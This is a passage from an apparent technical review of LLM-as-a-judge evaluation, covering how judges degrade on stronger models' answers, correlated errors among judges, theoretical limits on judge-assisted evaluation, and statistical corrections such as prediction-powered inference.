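After retraining, the change in a judge's score on old answers ranges from −3.3 to +2.1 points on DeepScaleR, the mathematics dataset, with an average of −1.1. On MMLU-Pro it ranges from −0.2 to +1.4. The average loss on old mathematics answers is about a quarter of the average gain on new ones, so a retrained judge is a reasonable replacement for the old one. The abstract says that DPO-trained judges consistently improve, but Mistral-24B with DPO lost 2.3 points on old mathematics answers.

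Another measure, CompatibilityShift, is A(strong, weak) − A(strong, strong), the change in a strong-trained judge's performance when it grades weak answers instead of strong ones. It averages −1.6 points on DeepScaleR, a smaller loss than the 3.6 points in the other direction. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in language models that were predicting text rather than judging answers. Models trained on older text did worse on newer text than models trained on newer text did on older text, and the loss grew with the gap in years. The asymmetry for judges may arise partly because strong answers were harder for them even before training.

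### Updating an old judge

A developer can continue training the old judge on new answers instead of retraining from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this on DeepScaleR with DPO. They took judges already trained for three passes over the weak models' answers and trained them for one pass over the strong models' answers. The table shows the judges' accuracy on strong models' answers to new questions.

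| Judge | Trained on weak answers | Weak, then strong | Trained on strong answers from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Continued training improved the Llama judge by 3.3 points but hardly changed the other two. All three stayed 3.7 to 4.3 points behind judges trained from scratch on stronger models' answers.

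Singh and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that the advantage of retraining from scratch "largely disappears". They base this on a chart in which RefreshAdvantage falls to about zero for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. But the plotted values, 0.0 and 0.7, match how much the updated judge improved on the old one, not the remaining gap between it and the judge trained from scratch. A value near zero therefore means that the update barely improved the judge.

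They also report that continued training improves FutureProof. For Ministral-8B, it rose from −1.6 to −0.4, but accuracy on stronger models' answers stayed the same while accuracy on weaker models' answers fell from 56.4% to 55.3%. FutureProof is the difference between these two accuracies, so a judge can improve it by getting worse at grading weaker models. Anyone using FutureProof should also check both accuracies.

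The extra training seems to have taught the judges more about the particular questions than about strong answers in general. Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B gained 3.0 and 3.3 points on new strong answers to questions from the training data. When a setting let the judges move further from their starting point, both improved on those questions but got worse on new ones. An update that included new questions might do better. The comparison with training from scratch is also uneven, because the updated judges were trained on each strong pair once and the judges trained from scratch three times.

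*VERA* (2026) also updates judges in stages. It trains them on an existing set of judgments and then on five batches of feedback from Chatbot Arena. Separately, it follows an auditing task with periodic human feedback. The public part of its evaluation uses fixed benchmarks instead of a series of stronger generators, so it doesn't test whether the updated judges can grade stronger models' answers.

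### New questions cost more than new generators

New models are often evaluated on new tests, so a judge may have to handle unfamiliar questions as well as unfamiliar answers. Singh and colleagues isolated the effect of new questions by using the same models to generate all the answers, then comparing new answers to questions in the training data with answers to questions outside it.

On DeepScaleR, the judges were less accurate on the new questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 4.9 points on average. Judges trained on weaker models' answers lost only 3.6 points when they graded stronger models' answers. Mistral-24B trained with SFT+DPO on stronger models' answers had the largest drop on the new questions, from 81.3% to 71.1%. On MMLU-Pro, the drops ranged from 1.1 to 4.5 points.

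Training clearly caused the gap here, because the untrained judges did about equally well on both sets of questions, with an average difference of 0.3 points, so the new questions were not much harder. The trained judges had learned something about the training questions, perhaps their answers, that did not help with other questions. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, by Huang, Bu and colleagues, reports a related weakness in fine-tuned judges, which could beat GPT-4 on test sets like their training data but generalised less well.

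The losses from grading stronger models' answers and from grading answers to new questions can add up. A Mistral-24B judge trained with SFT+DPO on weaker models' answers scored 76.9% on weaker models' answers to questions it had seen in training, but 65.2% on stronger models' answers to new questions. A developer who tested the judge on answers from new models but reused the training questions would miss much of that 11.7-point drop.

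### Was it strength, or just unfamiliarity?

The judges trained on weak answers met two changes at once, because the strong generators were both stronger and absent from training. Separating the effects requires a generator that is new to the judge but no stronger than those in training. The fall could then be split as follows:

effect of novelty = accuracy on new weak generators − accuracy on familiar weak generators

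effect of strength = accuracy on new strong generators − accuracy on new weak generators.

The two add up to FutureProof. But the weak test answers came from the same three generators as the weak training answers, and the same was true of the strong answers, so no condition tests a judge on an unseen generator of equal strength. Qwen2.5-32B could have provided a close approximation. It belongs to the strong group but was not in any judge's training set, and at 48.6% it is about as good on DeepScaleR as Gemma-3-12B. Testing the strong-trained judges on its answers would have provided an estimate of the effect of novelty, though an underestimate if the judges had already learned similar habits from Qwen2.5-7B.

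The same problem affects the main test, because every strong generator in it is a newer or larger relative of a weak one. Judges trained on answers from Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 were tested on answers from Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3. *CritICL* (2026), which gives a strong model examples of weaker models' mistakes to help it avoid them, found that failure patterns are much more similar within a model family than across families. A strong model from an unfamiliar family might therefore cause a larger drop than the one Singh and colleagues measured.

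Several 2026 studies tested evaluators on unfamiliar generators without arranging them by strength, and novelty alone often had little effect:

- *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects unsupported statements from the internal activity of a language model as it reads a response. Leaving a generator out, with the amount of training data held constant, changed the average AUC over six generators by no more than 0.004. The paper does not regard this as a fully controlled comparison.
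- *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on false statements that Qwen3-32B had inserted into scientific peer reviews. With errors inserted by two other models, scores generally moved by 0.05 or less. The models all followed the same list of error types, which probably made the errors more alike than natural ones would be.
- Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained an error detector on GPT-4o-mini's solutions and report that it generalises well to other models.
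- *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) learned small checking programs from GPT-4.1's answers and applied them unchanged to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They often still worked, but some helped only slightly and a few did slight harm.

These results make it more plausible that the answers' strength, and not just their unfamiliarity, caused part of the fall in the shelf-life study. They don't settle the question, because the evaluators and tasks differ from those in that study.

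*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) shows that changing the model that writes the answers can greatly affect judges' performance, even when the judges were never trained on the old model's errors. It took 200 questions, each with a correct and a flawed answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers to the same specification. All seven judges did worse on the new version, by 17.8 points on average, although GPT-4o had rated the flaws in both versions as about equally subtle. The judges' ranking mostly stayed the same, as it did for the image detectors. Outdated training is an unlikely explanation, since all seven judges did worse. The new flaws may have been harder to spot, but Claude wrote them on request, and a model's accidental mistakes may be different.

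None of these studies repeats the experiment by Singh and colleagues with today's models. Their best generator solved half of the mathematics problems, and their newest generator came out in March 2025. Current models solve far harder problems. The study also compares only two levels of model strength, so it can't show whether the loss would level off or keep growing as models get stronger.

The choice of questions also limits the result. They kept a question only if generators in both groups sometimes answered it correctly and sometimes incorrectly. This kept the comparison fair, but it removed every problem that only the strong generators could solve. Their answers to those problems are the most likely to be unlike anything in the old training data.

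Finally, both answers in each pair came from the same generator, so the study measures how well judges grade individual pairs, not how well they rank systems. Ranking also depends on how evenly the judges' errors are spread across generators.

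## Are the mistakes of stronger models harder to catch?

A given verifier usually finds a stronger model's mistakes harder to catch. When a language model checks answers without an answer key, it accepts slightly more of a strong model's correct answers than of a weak model's, but it misses far more of the strong model's wrong answers. One verifier rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers and only 17% of a strong model's. Nobody had fine-tuned these general-purpose verifiers on older models' answers, so outdated training data is very unlikely to explain the difference.

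### Fifteen models grade one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models of 2 to 72 billion parameters as both generators and verifiers. The generators answered 2,347 questions in mathematics, 1,196 on college subjects and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language, all taken from 12 benchmarks. A verifier read a question and one answer, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers labelled every answer as correct or incorrect using an answer key that the verifiers never saw.

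Strong models fail mostly on hard questions, while weak models also fail on easy ones, so pooling each generator's wrong answers would have made the comparison unfair. Zhou and colleagues instead compared all 15 generators on the same questions, with equal weight on each. Each generator answered every question 64 times. To calculate the true negative rate, they kept only the questions that every generator had got wrong at least once, drew one wrong answer per generator for each question, and averaged the results of eight such draws. They calculated the true positive rate the same way, using right answers to questions that every generator had got right at least once.

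The true positive rate was mostly above 0.7 and approached 1 for the strongest generators. The true negative rate fell as generators got stronger, in all three subjects and for nearly every verifier. The figures of 68% and 17% are for Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter verifier, grading mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B respectively. Zhou and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so the typical fall may be smaller.

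Faulty answer keys could explain some of the fall. If the key is wrong, a strong model is more likely than a weak one to give the true answer, which then counts as a mistake the verifier failed to catch. But this can lower the true negative rate by at most the share of questions with faulty keys. Faulty keys could explain the whole 51-point fall only if they affected more than half of the selected questions, which is hard to believe.

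### What this does to scores

A model's score is the share of its answers that the verifier accepts, rightly or wrongly. Only the two true negative rates in this example are measured.

| Generator | Truly correct (invented) | True positive rate (invented) | True negative rate (measured) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50% | 0.95 | 0.68 | 63.5% |
| Stronger | 60% | 0.95 | 0.17 | 90.2% |

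The stronger model is 10 points more accurate but scores almost 27 points higher. If the true negative rate had stayed at 0.68, the stronger model would have scored 69.8%, so about 20 of the 27 points come from the verifier missing more of its mistakes. A model that was right only 40% of the time would score 87.8% if its mistakes were as hard to catch as the stronger model's.

With a true negative rate of 0.17, a model that answers a share θ of questions correctly scores 0.83 + 0.12θ. Scores therefore range from 83% for a model that is always wrong to 95% for one that is always right, and a real gain of ten points raises the score by only 1.2 points. A verifier like this would exaggerate the difference between a weak generation of models and a strong one, and then barely separate the strong models from each other. The distortion might be smaller on a real benchmark, because the rate of 0.17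 applies to mathematics questions that every generator sometimes got wrong.

This result seems to contradict *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. But those judges only checked whether an answer matched their own, while the verifiers in the 15-model study read the generator's working and were often persuaded by it, whether or not it was right.

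### Coherent mistakes

Zhou and colleagues propose that weak models make mistakes that are easy to see, while strong models tend to make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it. In their example, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 (1 of the 36 combinations) or both pick odd primes (25 of them), so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18.

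Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added the combinations with an odd sum and concluded that the probability was 1. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, detected the contradiction, rejected the answer and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o omitted the case where both people pick 2, and its remaining steps led neatly to 25/36. The verifier accepted this answer, although it was evidently able to solve the problem. It followed GPT-4o's argument instead of checking it against its own solution.

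To test the explanation on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. These surface errors became less common as generators got stronger. This fits the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini is also a language model looking for mistakes, so it may have missed more of them in the strong models' answers. A more direct test would take wrong answers from a single generator and check whether verifiers reject those with surface errors more often than those without.

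Separate evidence suggests that omissions like GPT-4o's are hard to spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people and models chains of reasoning with a missing premise, a contradiction or an invented claim, and both groups found the missing premise hardest to detect. The models' success depended heavily on the prompt. They caught 31% of omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with one that listed types of error, and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains in both cases. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains.

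Better instructions might therefore help evaluators catch some of the mistakes they miss. Zhou and colleagues tried two other prompts with Qwen2.5-72B, one telling it to solve the problem first and the other to check the solution step by step. The true negative rate still fell as generators got stronger, but neither prompt listed the kinds of error to look for.

The kind of mistake also changes with model strength outside mathematics and in newer models. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) classified errors in scientific data analysis by models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models chose the wrong variables or the wrong part of the data less often. Their remaining errors were more often in the method or in how they described the relationship between variables. A reader probably has to understand the analysis to notice these errors, although the study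 didn't measure how easy they were to catch.

### How much does a more capable verifier help?

Zhou and colleagues scored verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Guessing would score 0.5. Overall, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, but the size of their advantage depended on the difficulty of the problem, measured by the share of correct answers across all 15 models' attempts.

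On hard mathematics problems, verification soon stopped improving with solving ability. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems where 20% to 30% of attempts succeeded, and Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%, but both verified answers with a balanced accuracy of around 0.7. On medium problems, where 40% to 50% of attempts succeeded, verification improved almost linearly with solving ability, though not steeply. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these and had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with about 0.70 for a model that solved half.

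Being able to solve a problem isn't enough to catch a mistake in someone else's solution, as in the example with the primes. On the easiest problems, nearly every model could find the answer, but some were much better verifiers than others. Qwen2.5-7B solved almost as many of these problems as Qwen3-32B, yet their balanced accuracies as verifiers differed by about 0.1.

Difficulty mainly affected whether verifiers recognised correct answers. Verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the generator's, so on hard problems they reject correct answers that differ from their own wrong ones. When GPT-4o rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39.1% of its explanations contained this kind of mistake. On hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, this made some verifiers worse than guessing. With three options, a verifier that always picks a wrong one rejects every correct answer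 and accepts about half of the wrong answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.25.

As a verifier, GPT-4o usually caught more mistakes than Qwen2.5-7B, but its lead shrank as the generators got stronger. On the ordinary-language reasoning questions, both caught fewer than half of the strongest generator's mistakes, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o. Filtering answers through a verifier therefore helped weak and mid-strength generators most. On one set of 181 mathematics problems, filtering by GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

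Verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict reduced the problem but did not remove it. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, and both still caught a smaller share of mistakes (the true negative rate) as generators got stronger. On the paper's heat maps, this rate drops from high to middling for the thinking verifiers and from high to low for ordinary ones. Unlike ordinary verifiers, the thinking verifiers caught a larger share of mistakes on easier problems than on harder ones. A separate check with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, showed the same decline as generators got stronger. None of these checks used long-reasoning models as generators.

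Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), a team that shares some members with theirs, did test such generators in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. A step counted as incorrect if it lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

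The weakest verifiers accepted nearly every step. The published scores imply that Qwen2.5-72B rejected only about 15% of the wrong steps, close to its 17% on Qwen3-32B's answers in the earlier study. GPT-5 did far better, accepting at least 78% of the correct steps and rejecting at least 78% of the wrong ones. A stronger verifier can therefore catch many of the mistakes that a weaker one misses.

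The three generators only partly fit the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest, made the mistakes that were easiest to catch, but Gemini 2.5 Pro made the ones that were hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions. With only three generators, this could be a peculiarity of Gemini's style, or it could mean that a model's strength only roughly predicts how hard its mistakes are to catch.

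Pandit and colleagues are somewhat optimistic about verification, because models usually judged their own steps correctly more often than they had written them correctly. This is a low bar, since a verifier that accepted every step would match the generator's success rate without catching any mistakes. Beating that rate shows that a model can catch some of its own mistakes without many false alarms, but not that it can catch most of them.

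### When the verifier would have made the same mistake

A coherent but wrong argument could mislead any verifier. A verifier may also miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. Both causes may have contributed to the fall from 68% to 17%, since Qwen2.5-72B was grading a Llama model in the first case and another Qwen model in the second. Similarity between models of the same family can't fully explain the fall, because nearly all the verifiers showed one, including those from other developers.

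*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates the two causes more cleanly. Six models answered medical questions about images, and each judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was in general and how convincing each model's mistakes were to all the verifiers. Even so, the odds that a verifier would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. A verifier that accepts 30% of comparable mistakes by other models would therefore accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

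Developers can avoid using the same model as generator and judge, but a different model may still be similar. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are with a statistic they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their answers were independent and their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 65.3% of the questions. If they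 actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.800 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models tend to resemble a good judge and deserve higher scores. After adjusting for accuracy, they found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

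A verifier's error rates on one set of mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to its error rates on another. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that developers should measure how often a verifier accepts mistakes by testing it on the generator's own mistakes, rather than on artificial ones or those of other models. If a developer wants to apply the result of a held-out-generator test to a model that doesn't exist yet, the test has to use other models' mistakes.

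### Do errors become more alike as models improve?

If stronger models increasingly make the same mistakes, replacing an old judge with a new one will help less than the new judge's accuracy suggests. Goel and colleagues found signs of this in 130 models from a public leaderboard. When they compared each model with similarly accurate models from other developers, the more accurate groups had more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same tendency in two leaderboard collections, one of 349 models and one of 71, even after allowing for shared developers and, where known, shared designs. In one collection, with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

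But models can get the same questions wrong simply because those questions are hard. Suppose two unrelated models each get 95% of the easy questions right and 45% of the hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model is wrong 30% of the time, so multiplying their error rates suggests that both will be wrong on 9% of questions. They are actually both wrong on about 15%, because their mistakes are concentrated in the hard half.

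Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both collections, adjusting for an estimate of how difficult each answer option was. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. However, the adjustment can hide shared mistakes. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, they seemed unrelated, because the adjustment treated whatever they all got wrong as difficult. Their similarity reappeared when the researchers added models from other developers. They conclude that one collection can't settle the question, but that the other shows some shared error, in clusters that follow developers and model families.

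Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty, and found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for explaining a bad score. If a judge and a generator both fail because a question is hard, another equally able judge will probably fail too, but if they fail because they were trained similarly, a judge trained differently might catch the mistake.

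The most recent evidence comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. On 400 pairs of responses, these three were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight judges were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation for the study's six frontier judges, which went from 0.465 to 0.467. But the adjustment used the small judges to identify difficult pairs, so it could miss pairs that are hard only for strong models.

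Wrong labels also make accurate judges appear to err together. If two judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of pairs, and 4% of the labels are wrong, both judges will seem to be wrong on most of the mislabelled pairs. That is enough to produce a correlation of 0.46 between their apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels had little effect on the correlation among their open-weight judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels would hardly matter. The frontier judges' errors may really be more alike, but the correlation of 0.56 probably overstates how much.

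A panel of judges offers limited protection against errors if its members make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent.

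Choosing judges from different developers may not help much either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen judge shared more errors with a Gemma judge than with a smaller Qwen judge. Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations between frontier and small open-weight judges, averaging 0.07, but the small judges were much less accurate. A majority vote of six frontier and five small judges was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for a vote of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

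## How much can a judge tell us about a model better than itself?

If a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades, its verdicts can at most double the value of a developer's ground-truth labels for that model. A developer with 200 labelled answers could then do at best as well as one with 400, even if the judge graded a million more. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved this for verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" and for developers who don't assume they already know the judge's error rates. The gain can be much smaller, and in the example below it is about 8%. The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

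### Agreement and bias

Let b be the model's true score, the share of its answers that are correct. Let p be the judge's true positive rate on this model's answers and q its true negative rate. Agreement is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the ground-truth label, and judge bias is the score from the judge minus the true score:

agreement = bp + (1 − b)q

bias = (1 − b)(1 − q) − b(1 − p).

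Wrong answers that the judge accepts raise the bias, and correct answers that it rejects lower it. Suppose b = 0.90, p = 0.90 and q = 0.40, and the model answers 1,000 questions.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The agreement is 0.85 and the bias is −0.03, so the model scores 87% instead of 90%. The judge looks fairly good by both measures, although it misses most of the model's mistakes.

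A judge with high agreement can still rank two models in the wrong order, because its errors can favour one model and count against the other. Suppose a judge agrees with the correct labels on 95% of each model's answers. If all its errors on one model are wrong answers that it accepts, a true score of 80% becomes 85%. If all its errors on the other are correct answers that it rejects, a true score of 88% becomes 83%, and the weaker model ranks higher. With agreement r, the judge's score for a model can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction, so agreement alone guarantees the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). If the models are two points apart, agreement must be above 99% on both.

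A judge that often mislabels answers can still rank models well if its errors don't depend on the model it is grading. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the right label 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. It kept the order of ten leading models almost intact on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When they instead used Llama-3 70B's answers as the labels, the order changed a great deal, even though 79% of those answers were right.

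### How a judge can reverse a ranking

A judge that grades models against its own answers can rank models better than itself in exactly the wrong order. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and three models get those 80 right plus some of the other 20. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers wrong, so the more of them a model gets, the lower its score.

| Model | Truly correct | Score with the judge's answers as the key |
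|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 80 | 100 |
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
| Model B | 90 | 90 |
| Model C | 100 | 80 |

When a judge's answers serve as the key, a model loses a mark for each question it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues proved that if every question has two possible answers and every model is right wherever the judge is, the judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. They illustrated this on MMLU, using GPT-4's answers as the key to grade Claude Sonnet and two fictional models, which they made by correcting some of Claude's mistakes.

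Real models rarely fit this pattern exactly. A better model usually gets a few questions wrong that the judge gets right, and the two can give different wrong answers when a question has several options. That is probably why Llama-3 70B's answers scrambled the ranking of the ten leading models without fully reversing it. The pattern is still plausible, since earlier research on classifiers found that the better of two classifiers is mostly right wherever the weaker one is right.

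Judges that read a model's working can overrate better models rather than underrate them, as in the study of 15 models. A developer therefore can't correct for a judge's weakness just by assuming that better models deserve higher scores than they got.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method that uses a few ground-truth labels to correct a large number of cheap verdicts:

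1. Run the judge on a large number of the model's answers and record the share it accepts.
2. Get ground-truth labels for a small random sample of the model's answers.
3. In that sample, subtract the share the judge accepts from the share that is truly correct.
4. Add the difference to the score from step 1.

For example, suppose the judge accepts 87% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200 labelled answers, 180 are correct but the judge accepts only 174. The judge's score on the sample is therefore 3 points too low, and adding 3 points to 87% gives a corrected score of 90%. When the sample is random, this method gives the right score on average, however bad the judge is.

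Any one estimate can still be far off, because the correction depends on a small sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the PPI estimate in terms of the judge's two rates. With n labels and unlimited verdicts, the variance in this example is 0.149/n, while the plain average of the labels has a variance of 0.09/n, so the developer would have got a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

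A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (judge's score on all answers − judge's score on the labelled ones).

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 the method is ordinary PPI. The best λ in the example is 0.24.

| Method, with 200 labels and unlimited verdicts | Standard error | Number of labels that would do as well alone |
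|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 2.1 points | 200 |
| PPI | 2.7 points | 121 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 2.0 points | 215 |

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between true and judged scores on this model's answers. The judge's verdicts account for a share ρ² of the variance in the labels. With enough verdicts, a developer can remove that share of the uncertainty, but only more labels can reduce the rest. So n labels combined with verdicts give an estimate at most as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) labels alone would. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better with the same labels and verdicts, unless it also uses information about the individual questions.

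If a is the share of answers that the judge accepts, then

ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / [a(1 − a)].

In the example, this is 0.09 × 0.09 / (0.87 × 0.13), or about 0.07. Since 1/(1 − 0.07) is about 1.08, the judge adds about 8% to the effective number of labels.

Neither high agreement nor low bias shows that a judge is useful. A program that accepted 90% of this model's answers at random would have an agreement of 0.82 and no bias, but its ρ would be 0. Agreement can also rise while the judge becomes less useful. If p were 0.95 and q were 0.17 (Qwen2.5-72B's true negative rate on a strong model's answers), agreement would rise to 0.87, but the judge would add only about 2%.

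### Why the gain is at most a factor of two

The main theorem applies when agreement is at least one half and no higher than b. The upper limit means that the judge makes at least as many mistakes in grading as the model makes in answering. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most one half. Since 1/(1 − ρ²) is then at most 2, the judge can at most double the value of the labels.

Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The developer gains most if the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and its mistakes are to reject 100 correct ones as well. The 800 accepted answers are then all correct, but only half of the 200 rejected answers are wrong, and the verdicts don't show which half. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and the labels are as useful as 1.8 times as many labels would be without the judge. A step in the proof by Dorner and colleagues implies a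 general limit of 2b, where b is the share of questions the model gets right, so the gain approaches a full doubling only when the model is almost always right.

The limit is even lower for the judge that reversed the ranking. On yes-or-no questions, if the model is right whenever the judge is, scoring the model against the judge's answers adds at most 12.5% to the effective number of labels. The limit is higher if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. It is a factor of 4 if the judge makes at least half as many mistakes, and a factor of 20 if it makes at least a tenth as many.

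The theorem doesn't cover every evaluation of a new model. On a benchmark where the best model scores 30%, a judge that rejected every answer would agree with 70% of the labels, which breaks the condition that agreement is no higher than b. The condition can also fail when b is a win rate against other models, because winning 60% of comparisons doesn't mean a model is only 60% accurate. The general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still holds in these cases. For a model with a 60% win rate, a judge that correctly identifies 85% of wins and 85% of losses makes the labels worth about 1.9 times as many, which is still close to the theorem's limit.

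The theorem also assumes that the developer must learn the judge's error rates on the new model from labels. A developer who already knew p and q could work out b from the verdicts alone, however weak the judge was, unless p + q was exactly 1. So if a held-out-generator test could establish that the rates stay the same for future models, developers could avoid the limit.

The same limit applies to human graders. If the majority vote of crowd workers is right less often than the model, using their verdicts can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

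### Tests on the models of 2024

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory on models that are now obsolete. They graded six models on MMLU, using answers from GPT-4, Claude Sonnet or Llama-3 70B as the key. The possible gain stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when the strongest judges graded Llama-2 7B, a much weaker model. They also used MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbots' responses to the same prompt. With GPT-4 as judge, the possible gain was below a factor of two for all six chatbots, but close to two for some.

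Letting the judge, Llama-3.1 405B, give a probability for each option instead of choosing one helped a little. The gain increased for every model, but it stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is stronger than the judge. It slightly exceeded two for Llama-3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge.

They also checked whether a judge that is weaker overall might be much more useful in particular subjects. GPT-4's gain in grading the stronger Claude and Llama-3.1 405B varied widely across the 57 subjects but never reached two. Even when Claude graded GPT-4, the gain exceeded two in only six subjects.

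### When the correction goes wrong

Prediction-powered inference needs new labels for every model, so a developer may prefer to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. The correction by Lee, Zeng and colleagues allows this. It estimates the true score as (a + q − 1)/(p + q − 1), where a is the share of answers the judge marks correct, p is the share of correct answers it marks correct, and q is the share of incorrect answers it marks incorrect. When p + q is close to 1, the denominator is small, so a small error in p or q can cause a large error in the estimate.

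In the running example, p + q − 1 is 0.3. Suppose a developer measured the rates on an older model and then graded a new one that is also right 90% of the time but makes subtler mistakes, so that q is now 0.2. The judge accepts 89% of the new model's answers, which is one point too low. Correcting with the old rates gives 0.29/0.3, or 97%, which is seven points too high and much worse than the uncorrected estimate.

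*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found errors of this kind in real data. Two judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives Gemma's true lead and each method's estimate of it, in percentage points.

| Method | Biology, Mistral Large as judge | Biology, Gemma 4 31B as judge | Mathematics, Mistral Large as judge | Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B as judge |
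|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

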